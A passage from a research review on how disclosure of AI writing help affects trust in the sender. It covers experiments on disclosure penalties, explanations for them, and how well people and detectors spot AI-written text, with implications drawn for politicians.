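Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, tested this loss of trust far more widely in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which reports thirteen experiments. The university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports more than 5,000 participants, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports more than 3,000. Trust in the person or firm that disclosed AI use fell in all thirteen experiments. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

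These percentages are hard to compare with the Airbnb figures because a percentage fall depends on where the scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 16%, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would give a fall of 20%. Still, the loss was large enough to matter in very different kinds of work.

In the grading experiment, as Glessmer (2025) describes it in notes on the study, students heard that the professor had used AI, heard that the professor had used a human teaching assistant, or heard nothing about help. They trusted the professor least in the AI version, so delegation alone doesn't explain the loss of trust. This suggests that audiences may not treat a chatbot like a human speechwriter. But grading is a judgement about the student, and students may want a person to make it even if they wouldn't care who drafted the professor's welcome address. Glessmer also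 notes that people trusted someone who used AI less than they trusted an AI system working on its own, so a general distrust of machines can't fully explain the result either.

Schilke and Reimann had senders soften the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. Calling AI just a tool didn't help either, according to *I Use AI at Work*, an article the two researchers wrote for the Mexican business school EGADE. The journal that published the experiments reports in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* that the penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A rule requiring everyone to disclose would therefore not remove the penalty, although it would spread it more evenly.

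The researchers attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, gives the example of a personnel manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may feel that she sidestepped the human judgement hiring calls for, and may trust her decisions less even if the shortlist is good. The follow-up again found lower trust after disclosure, in a new experiment and in a replication.

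If legitimacy is the reason, the penalty should shrink where AI help seems normal. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, gives some support for this, noting that trust fell less among participants who liked AI or thought it accurate. But Ober quotes Reimann as saying that the loss also appeared among people who knew AI well and used it often. They trusted others less for using AI to write, though many of them presumably use chatbots for their own writing.

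*LLM or Human?* also describes an experiment by Rae (2024) in which a label mentioning AI lowered readers' opinion of the creator's qualifications and effort but did not affect their trust in the text.

### Being found out

Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when someone else reveals the AI use, for instance after running the text through a detector, and called this the worst possible outcome for trust. The two researchers include this larger drop among their findings in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article for their own institution, the University of Arizona, but give no figure there for the difference.

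For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a conference paper, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the Instagram account of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States. The messages covered melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had helped to make them. One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a denial that the CDC had used it. A third group saw a badge and caption stating that AI had edited the messages, and a fourth saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated them. The fifth group saw the messages without any notice, then read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for such posts and choosing not to disclose it.

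People in the exposure group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale (about a third of a standard deviation) than people who had known about the AI from the start. They also considered the agency less transparent.

The effect of early disclosure on trust in the CDC is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. According to its results section, disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but according to its discussion, early disclosure had no effect on the agency's credibility. The 0.18 figure probably combines the early-disclosure groups with the exposure group, who also knew about the AI by the time they rated the CDC. If the five groups were about equal in size, the half-point gap would account for nearly all of the 0.18-point drop, and early disclosure would have barely reduced trust in the CDC.

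People who saw an AI notice rated the messages 0.18 points less credible, against an average of 6.1 out of 7, and answered slightly fewer factual questions about them correctly. The paper describes the drop in correct answers as 17% less information retained, but the underlying estimate looks like a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Since participants got about 79% of the answers right, that is roughly three percentage points.

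The half-point gap is the best available estimate of what exposure adds for a well-known sender, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI use. Participants in the exposure group learned that the CDC had used AI, had chosen not to disclose it, and had been caught by the press. Politicians usually face the same combination when their AI use is exposed.

### How much the AI wrote

Readers also react to the AI's share of the work. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026, first released in October 2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues varied the disclosed share in steps of ten percentage points. The 261 participants, recruited in Japan, each read four texts and rated the supposed author on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, among other things. They then saw a notice that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text,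 with the sentences in question highlighted, and rated the author again. OpenAI's GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, and the researchers assigned the percentages at random.

Every rating fell further as the stated share of AI help grew. For factual texts such as a news report or an equipment manual, the model's estimates imply that a middling level of AI involvement reduced trustworthiness by about 0.8 points per question on a seven-point scale. For personal letters of thanks or encouragement, the drop was about a third of a point larger. The paper suggests that AI use raised the perceived competence of people who wrote such letters, but its estimates imply only that their competence ratings fell by less than those of people who wrote factual texts.

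One of the eighteen texts was a political campaign speech. The researchers grouped it with an apology letter and a comment on a news article as persuasive texts, and found that the group lost about as much trust as the factual texts. The grouped result doesn't show how much trust the speech lost by itself, and participants read the speech only 55 times, five times at each of eleven levels of AI help. Participants' comments suggest that the average hides differences between the texts, since several objected to any AI help with an apology.

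Other comments in the same experiment were favourable. The most common explanation overall, given in 183 of 929 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately, as an assistant. About two-thirds of these comments came from people told that AI had written less than half of the text. People who reported more skill with AI marked authors down less. When the interface indicated that AI had written none of the text, some readers raised their opinion of the author.

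In April 2026, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins reported an exception to the general rule in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. They showed 547 people a message from someone called JT in favour of remote work, either as a work email or as a social media post. Participants were then told that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present JT's own thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. They rated their trust in JT on a seven-point scale.

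| Who wrote the message | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

JT lost about 0.8 points of trust when AI helped with the social media post, but the small difference on the email could easily be chance. Perhaps people expect a work email to be useful and a social media post to be personal, though the experiment didn't test why. When the message was fully automated, JT lost well over a point in both settings. If the pattern carries over to politics, a minister would lose little trust by admitting to AI help with a departmental circular, more by admitting to it with a personal post, and most by admitting that nobody in the office had overseen the draft.

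Participants penalized the disclosure of AI help without foreseeing that they would. Asked in general terms, they rated disclosure as important, at 5.4 out of 7, and on average predicted that it would leave their view of a text about the same. Sahebi and colleagues call the clash between wanting disclosure and penalizing it a paradox. The participants' failure to predict their own reactions is a reason for caution with polls that ask voters how they would feel about a politician who admitted using AI.

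The evidence is mixed on whether careful wording can persuade readers that the AI did little. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", and Schilke and Reimann's proofreading notice still lowered trust. But Long and colleagues cite a study of news headlines by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which most readers took an AI label to mean full automation. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity, the penalty disappeared. Readers may need to know what the human did as well as what the AI did. The notice about JT's email credited JT with the thoughts, while a three-word caption such as "edited by AI" leaves readers free to assume that the AI did everything.

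### Where a label did no harm

*Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024) varied both the text and what readers believed about it, while most experiments vary only the belief. The researchers worked at the International Food Policy Research Institute, which had published ordinary blog posts about its academic papers, and they had ChatGPT write posts about the same papers. The study had 366 readers in eleven African and Asian countries, mostly with postgraduate degrees. Each received one post and a statement about its origin, which was false half the time. The table shows the approximate share who rated the post's overall quality high or very high, calculated from the study's estimates.

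| Who wrote the post | Readers told that researchers wrote it | Readers told that AI generated it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 70% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 65% |

Readers gave the lowest ratings to ChatGPT posts presented under the researchers' name, which amounts to covert AI ghostwriting. When a statement disclosed the AI's role, readers rated the ChatGPT posts almost as highly as the human posts. Keenan and colleagues conclude that readers penalize ambiguity about who wrote something and that an honest statement removes the penalty.

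The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The recovery is statistically significant for the overall rating, but not for either of the two measures the researchers had chosen in advance. The explanation is also doubtful. The covert posts carried a firm statement that researchers had written them, so the authorship was ambiguous only to readers who disbelieved it. Readers may have found ChatGPT's posts a little thin, and forgiven this in a machine but not in a team of experts. The experiment also measured the quality of the posts, not trust in their authors, so it doesn't contradict Schilke and Reimann.

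The wording of the AI statement may have helped. It said that the researchers had reviewed and edited the text as needed and took "full responsibility" for it. In Goffman's terms, this told readers that the researchers were still the text's principals, though not its authors. A politician could say the same, as long as somebody in the office had actually reviewed the draft.

PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports that AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive in a study of more than 1,500 Americans. This result is about the message, so labels could still reduce trust in the sender.

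Some signs suggest that resistance to AI is weakening. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis, the average reaction to AI was negative by 0.21 standard deviations. It was negative by 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and by 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. When the AI had limited autonomy, the average was close to zero. But individual results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find either a strong dislike of AI or a strong preference for it.

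The meta-analysis measures how consumers respond to AI itself, such as an algorithm that gives them advice, not what they think of someone who used AI to write. Its studies run only to 2023, when chatbots were still new. Later research on creative writing points to the opposite conclusion. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) describes sixteen experiments with more than 27,000 people, in which readers consistently valued a text less if they believed AI had written it, alone or with a human writer. Schilke and Reimann think it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will fade.

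### From written vignettes to public figures

Most of these studies use vignettes, short written scenarios about an invented person. Researchers can change one detail and hold everything else constant, so the results are good evidence that knowing about AI help causes a loss of trust. But the method also makes that detail unusually prominent, because a reader who has seen only one email from JT and a remark about ChatGPT has little else to judge JT by. Voters may have followed a minister for ten years and know the minister's party, record and manner, so a disclosure would probably change their opinion less. The near absence of an effect on trust in the CDC is consistent with that. However, people don't expect personal feeling in an agency's message about strep throat, and those who feel they know a politician could be more disappointed than strangers would be.

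Nearly all the senders in these experiments are private people or firms acting for themselves. An Airbnb host who uses AI can mislead a guest only about the host. A legislator who uses AI also faces Megan Mitton's objection that members should do their own thinking. But voters expect politicians to have staff, whereas few guests expect a host to have a ghostwriter. An experiment comparing a politician who uses a chatbot with one who uses a speechwriter would address both points. The closest case in these studies is the professor with a teaching assistant.

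Participants also give their ratings once, within minutes, with nothing at stake. Researchers who looked for consequences found little. In the CDC experiment, people clicked on links to further information equally often whatever they had learned about AI use, and readers in Keenan and colleagues' study were about equally willing to share or use a post. Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether anyone would refuse to rent from a host. A lower rating may not lose a politician any votes, but repeated disclosures, or one that opponents keep bringing up, could do more damage than these one-time ratings suggest.

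The experiments also don't test spoken delivery. Their participants read text on a screen, whereas an audience in a chamber sees the speaker, hears them hesitate and watches them answer interruptions. Good delivery might persuade listeners that the speaker means the words, whoever or whatever drafted them. It might equally make a later disclosure more damaging, because people who were moved by a speech have more reason to feel cheated than people who skimmed an email about remote work.

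## Why known AI help lowers trust

Researchers have offered several explanations for the disclosure penalty. AI help may suggest that the sender made little effort, or it may break a norm about how people should do such work. It may also make the message weaker evidence about the sender, or audiences may wrongly assume that the AI did everything. More than one explanation can be true, but each implies different advice for a politician.

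### Too little effort

For the University of Kent paper *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett ran six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people for using AI on various tasks. Participants minded little when the task was practical, such as writing code or planning a schedule. They minded most when it was a love letter, an apology or a wedding vow, and thought the user lazier, less caring and less trustworthy. Claessens and colleagues argue that effort matters partly as evidence of how much someone cares, so a person who saves time on a wedding vow seems not to care much about the wedding.

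If AI help lowers trust because it suggests less effort, help from another person should lower trust just as much. Bingjie Liu of Ohio State University led a test of this in which 208 people imagined a friendship with someone called Taylor, according to The Lantern, the university's student newspaper. Participants thought a friend who used AI on a message had made less effort than one who wrote it alone, according to Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023). But they did not rate AI help and help from another person significantly differently for effort or appropriateness, the university reported in *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023). This supports the view that using a chatbot is like using a speechwriter. However, a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference, and students in Schilke and Reimann's research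 trusted a professor less for using AI than for using a teaching assistant.

AI use can also look like extra effort. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had all asked AI for suggestions about personal communication. Most saw another person's use of it as a sign of commitment to the relationship. One woman almost cried when she learned that her mother had consulted a chatbot about how to talk to her. The mother had made an extra effort, whereas an office that has AI draft its condolence letters is usually trying to save work.

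### A breach of what seems proper

Greeting cards take little effort, and hardly anyone objects to them. Researchers writing for PsyPost attribute this to honesty, since everyone knows the sender didn't write the card. In their experiments, people felt as guilty about having a friend secretly write a message as about using AI. The researchers measured senders' guilt, not recipients' trust, but their results suggest that people care about the rules for an occasion as well as the effort.

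Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust as a loss of legitimacy, which their 2026 follow-up divides into three judgements: whether the sender's way of working is typical, whether the sender is committed to the job, and whether the sender is authentic. Ninety-four people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted the notice trusted the director nearly half a standard deviation less and rated him lower on all three judgements.

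The researchers propose that an unusual practice catches people's attention and then makes them question the sender's commitment and sincerity. The ratings fit this sequence but can't establish it, because the experiment varied only the disclosure. The explanation also overlaps with the one about effort, because Schilke and Reimann count effort as part of commitment. Not everyone shares the norm, either. When Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about the personnel manager described earlier, 54 had no concerns about whether her use of ChatGPT was appropriate.

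### Weaker evidence about the sender

A message is diagnostic if it helps the listener tell one kind of sender from another, such as sincere from insincere. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI help makes a sender look cold or only makes a warm message less diagnostic. Either effect would lower the sender's ratings in experiments on thanks and apologies, so they also tested messages that make people look bad, such as boasting and blaming. If people think worse of anyone who uses AI, they should rate a sender who boasts or blames even lower when AI helped. If AI help only makes the message less diagnostic, they should rate that sender less harshly.

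In their first study, 119 Americans imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend, John. After neighbours criticized the plan, John sent a text message that either apologized or blamed the participant. ChatGPT had written both messages, but only half of the participants saw a label stating that AI had helped with parts of the text. All participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 meant the message did not help tell warm people from cold ones.

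Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame scored 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50. The drop for the apology was statistically significant, but the rise for the blame could have been chance. The question was also ambiguous, since "the way that John did" could include his use of AI.

The second study tested preregistered predictions with 280 participants. It also covered thanks and boasts, and participants rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale.

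| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he apologized or gave thanks. He seemed slightly warmer when he boasted or blamed someone, but those differences were not significant. So the study did not show that AI help makes an unpleasant sender seem either colder or warmer. With about 35 people in each group, it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

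AI help, then, seems mainly to make messages less informative about the sender's warmth. It also made John look less competent, lowering his average rating from 4.70 to 4.09, with no clear difference between kinds of message. Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Of the 145 reasons the researchers identified for John's use of AI, 73 were that he needed help finding words, while only 11 mentioned laziness and 9 a lack of regard for the recipient. People may more easily forgive a neighbour who struggles for words than a legislator, whose job consists largely of speaking.

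The fall in perceived competence may also explain why the warehouse director lost trust over a dismissal notice, even though such a message has little warmth to lose. One trust question was whether participants would be comfortable giving him a critical task they could not monitor, and the answer depends on his ability as well as his kindness.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true with how often it would appear if the belief were false. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

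Suppose that 1,000 politicians apologize and half of them are sincere. A sincere politician writes a good apology 80% of the time, and an insincere one manages it 30% of the time. That makes 400 good apologies from sincere politicians and 150 from insincere ones. A listener who hears a good apology should therefore put the chance of sincerity at 400 out of 550, or about 73%, up from 50%. As a formula:

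P(sincere, given a good apology) = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose they all use AI, which raises the rates to 95% and 90%. Sincere politicians then give 475 good apologies and insincere ones give 450, so a good apology raises the chance of sincerity only to about 51%. A bad apology also becomes weaker evidence of insincerity, lowering the chance of sincerity to 33% rather than the 22% it would be without AI.

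This calculation doesn't assume that insincere people use AI more. If they were twice as likely as sincere people to use it, a good apology with known AI help would leave the chance of sincerity at about 35%, well below where it started. AI use would then be evidence of insincerity, as people who call it lazy or uncaring seem to believe it is.

A listener who only suspects AI use has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose the listener thinks sincere and insincere politicians are each 30% likely to use AI. A sincere politician then produces a good apology 84.5% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 95%) and an insincere one 48% of the time, so the chance that a good apology is sincere is about 64%. The listener gives a politician who wrote every word the same 64% chance of being sincere, instead of 73%, because they can't tell that apology from one written with AI help. The same reasoning applies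 to any message that is easier to produce for people who mean it, including signals between states.

The score that Khadpe and colleagues used has the same form as Bayes' rule when both kinds of sender are equally common. It fell from 0.75 to 0.50, close to the fall from 73% to 51% here, but the match is partly coincidence because ratings from 1 to 9 are not probabilities.

Something similar has happened on Freelancer.com, where programmers and other freelancers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before chatbots, tailoring a proposal more closely to the job (by one standard deviation) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once AI writing became common, tailoring no longer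 predicted this, and employers would pay much less for it.

After the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, the correlation between tailored letters and employers' replies fell by 52%, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the link also weakened for letters written without it. Some of those writers may have used ChatGPT instead, but any who wrote their own letters suffered from the general doubt, as the politician does in the example. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores from past jobs, which may favour established workers over newcomers. If voters reacted to speeches the same way, they would rely more on politicians' records, and new candidates would find it harder to make an impression.

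### Mistaking help for full automation

The remaining explanation is that audiences misunderstand the label. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this early in the spread of chatbots in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, which reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. In the first, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy ratings and people's willingness to share it by 2.7 percentage points, whether it was true or false and whether AI or a human had written it. Labelling headlines as false had more than three times the effect.

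In the second experiment, the penalty from the AI label disappeared when readers learned that AI had only polished the text or drafted it from a journalist's sources. There was a measurable penalty when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and it was about as large when they read no explanation.

These judgements were about headlines, and the harm was only about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Readers have good reason to think an unsupervised AI makes more factual errors, and learning that a journalist was involved removes much of that worry. An apology raises other worries, and explaining who wrote the first draft may not remove them.

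### What the explanations predict

| Explanation | Heavy human editing | Routine notice or apology | If everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Restores trust if the audience believes in the work | Larger loss for an apology | Loss continues where people value the effort itself |
| Breach of a norm | Helps if it makes the practice acceptable for the occasion | Larger loss where the norm demands personal words | Loss fades as AI use becomes normal |
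| Weaker evidence | Helps if the edits reveal something about the sender | Little loss for a notice, which was never evidence of character | Good messages earn less trust, whoever sends them |
| Assumed automation | Removes the loss once the audience knows | Loss in both until the sender explains | Loss fades if people learn that AI help is usually partial |

Researchers have most often tested the predictions about human work, and the results are mixed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers found research abstracts clearest when people had written them and AI had edited them, and gave fully AI-written abstracts the lowest scores for quality and trust. But Claessens and colleagues found that people who used AI for personal messages lost standing even if they finished the task themselves and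 gave good reasons. Schilke and Reimann's proofreading notice didn't prevent a loss of trust either. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), which covers the sixteen creative-writing experiments mentioned earlier, reports that several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. Correcting readers' assumption that AI wrote everything therefore seems to help most with informative texts. None of these experiments varied how heavily a politician had edited an AI draft.

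The British studies confirm that known AI help does more harm to apologies than to practical tasks. This counts against assumed automation as the whole explanation, but the other three explanations all predict it. The messages that boast or blame are better for telling those three apart, because a sender who seems lazy or improper should look worse whatever the message. John did not look any colder, though he did look less competent.

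One study has directly tested the prediction about a future in which everyone uses AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, each review four pieces of code. A note with each piece stated whether its author had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent reviewers thought the author was, although they rated junior authors lower. Butler and colleagues also cite research by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted AI. There, only reviewers who had not adopted AI penalized its use.

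These results support the view that the penalty fades as AI becomes normal, but they come from code review, where AI use is easy to accept. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each reviewer noticed the note, though some evidently did, since reviewers mentioned AI more often when the note appeared. Reviewers can also judge code by reading it, whereas someone listening to an apology is trying to judge the speaker. If AI makes good apologies easy for everyone, getting used to AI won't make the words better evidence about the speaker.

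## Whether listeners notice AI help they are not told about

Listeners can't hold AI help against a speaker unless they know about it or suspect it. In most disclosure experiments, the researchers tell them about it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked what happens when nobody tells them. They first released an experiment with 647 American adults, then published it with a second experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior*, for a total of just over 1,300 people.

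### Readers with no information

Participants in the first experiment imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four. One group read that Alex had written the email word by word, another that a chatbot had generated it and Alex had changed nothing, and a third that either might be true. The remaining participants read nothing about AI, as with an ordinary email.

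Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a single score, where zero is roughly average.

| What readers knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was much larger than in the Airbnb experiments, probably because Alex had the chatbot write the whole message. But readers who were told nothing about who wrote the message thought as well of Alex as readers who were told that Alex wrote every word.

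The scores also allow a rough estimate of how strongly people suspected AI. Suppose an unsure reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones, where p is the chance the reader gives to AI:

impression when unsure = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

The unsure group's score of 0.13 then implies that p was about 19%. For readers with no information, the same calculation gives a figure slightly below zero, and the margin of error allows at most about 6%. The method assumes that people mix their impressions in this way, but Zhu and Molnar point out that they may not, because wrongly accusing a friend can be worse than being naive. A suspicious reader could give Alex the benefit of the doubt and still rate Alex highly.

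Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, since 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. That comparison is loose, because on average participants had done so on only about two of the 14 days, and some had only edited their own words. For a message written entirely by a chatbot, 19% may be a reasonable guess or even a high one. Participants did know that people use AI for messages, and guessed on average that 42% of Americans had at some point used a chatbot for them. But the readers with no information apparently didn't think of this while reading Alex's email, and seem to have made almost no allowance for AI.

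The second experiment, seven months later, involved 654 new participants and more casual messages: a dating profile, a social media post about an internship and texts apologizing for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same, according to *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026). Participants who were not told whether AI was used assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than anyone else, though Molnar wrote in The Conversation that they were a little more forgiving when they knew about the AI.

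The messages were imaginary. The first experiment took place in late 2024, and suspicion may have grown since. Suspicion also depends on the setting. Molnar told Dolan that in universities, vigilance about AI can become "full-on paranoia", and that he did not yet know what triggers it elsewhere. He was testing whether high stakes do, or having been fooled by an AI message. Suspicion may be growing in legislatures too. Elin Jones in Wales and Megan Mitton in New Brunswick both listened to colleagues' speeches with AI in mind, but they hear far more speeches than most voters do.

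### What sets off suspicion

Book reviews offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. In 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer voiced an unprompted suspicion that AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category.

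Gardening books came second, at 5.7%. Some of their reviewers cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures that looked AI-made. Elsewhere, reviewers often used "AI-generated" just as an insult for shallow writing. These complaints come from dissatisfied customers, so they probably overstate how often ordinary readers think of AI. If political audiences behave similarly, a speech on AI policy will attract more suspicion than one on drainage, and some people who call a speech AI-written will only mean that it was dull.

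Listeners also doubt genuine speakers. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports a listening test in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real or synthetic. They recognized 71.2% of the synthetic voices, about the same share as listeners did in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real ones, down from 72.7%. Although the test covered synthetic voices rather than people speaking words written by AI, it suggests that growing awareness of fakes can make people more distrustful without making them better at detecting fakes.

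### A chatbot's words in a person's mouth

Someone reading an email has only the words, but a politician's audience can also see and hear the speaker. An experiment that long predates ChatGPT suggests that a speaker's physical presence makes listeners less likely to suspect a machine. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had a 23-year-old graduate student hold conversations in which a chatbot chose everything she said. A researcher in the next room listened through a hidden microphone, typed the other person's words into the chatbot and read its replies into the student's earpiece. She repeated them aloud, which made her purely an animator in Goffman's sense.

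Participants thought they were having a ten-minute chat with another volunteer. All of them spoke aloud, but some sat facing the student while others read the chatbot's replies on a screen. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who used the screen said they felt they had been talking to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the student.

However, 15 of those 20 people noticed that something was wrong and suspected that the student was acting or giving scripted answers. The group of 20 also felt less comfortable than the people at the screen and rated their partner as no more human-like. A human speaker seems to hide a chatbot only from people who are not looking for one. In a separate test, where participants knew that they might be talking to a chatbot, having a person speak its words did not help it to pass as human.

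The groups were tiny, and the chatbots, such as Cleverbot, were very poor by today's standards. Replies also took about four to six seconds to arrive, which would make anyone seem odd. There appears to be no controlled repeat with a modern chatbot, but chatbots have since become much more convincing. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it, rather than the person, as the human 73% of the time.

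In *GIFT-AI*, Geoghegan (2025) describes the closest successor to the 2015 experiment, a teaching exercise at the University of Gothenburg. Groups of master's students questioned a person and a chatbot, each answering through a human mediator. The students usually identified the chatbot quickly from its wordiness, formality and strained attempts at slang. But they knew one of the two was a chatbot, and the exercise had none of the controls of an experiment.

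AI may also find it harder to imitate casual talk than to write a speech. Lucas Bietti, a researcher quoted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025), found that chatbots copied their conversation partner too closely, handled filler words badly and didn't begin or end conversations naturally. A prepared speech has few filler words and no partner to copy, so it gives listeners fewer of these clues that AI helped write it.

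Audiences also expect politicians to read from scripts, so legislators who hear a stilted speech already have an explanation for it, whereas the people who met the student had to invent one for her stilted answers. That may help explain why nobody in the New Brunswick chamber seemed to react when Bill Oliver read out the chatbot's remarks, though some of them may not have been listening.

### How well people spot AI text when they try

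People who are looking for AI text usually do little better than guess. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gathered 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants. The participants could not reliably tell human writing from the output of any of six AI models, including small ones that anyone can download. People who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate, while political leanings made no detectable difference. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, as participants tired.

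Professional readers also often struggle to recognize AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews research on this, including a test in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic theses. They recognized 57% of the AI texts and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI. In a smaller study in the same review, eight spine surgeons could not tell which applicants' personal statements AI had written.

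A few people are much better at spotting AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half written by journalists and half by AI. Four rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing. The other five often used them for work such as editing and copywriting. The results for the first 60 articles were as follows.

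| | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI writing experience | 57% | 52% |
| Frequent AI writing experience | 93% | 4% |

The inexperienced group did about as well as chance, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They took unusual words or a neutral tone as signs of AI. The experienced readers knew which words chatbots overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", and looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

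Individual experts were less reliable than their majority vote. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, and none of those written with instructions to sound human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The researchers recruited four of the five experts after noticing how well the first one did, so the results show what skilled readers can achieve rather than how an average ChatGPT user would do. All the AI articles came from 2024 models, and readers have to keep learning as models change.

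Frequent AI users in Zhu and Molnar's study did not suspect AI use, while those in Russell and colleagues' study caught nearly all the AI-written text. The results are compatible because Russell and colleagues told their readers to look for AI and paid them to explain each verdict. A journalist who wants to know whether a minister's article is AI-written could hire five such readers, but the minister's constituents will mostly read it for its content.

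Recognizing AI writing by its characteristic words may become harder as people adopt them. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which drew on more than a million hours of recorded speech, found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech after the chatbot's release. A legislator who says "delve" in an unscripted answer may have picked up the word from a colleague.

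### A detector that adds up words

AI-text detectors automate the search for such patterns. Many use neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain to someone accused of using AI. Detectors can also look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a chatbot's wording, but only if the AI's provider has put one there. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so people can inspect every step.

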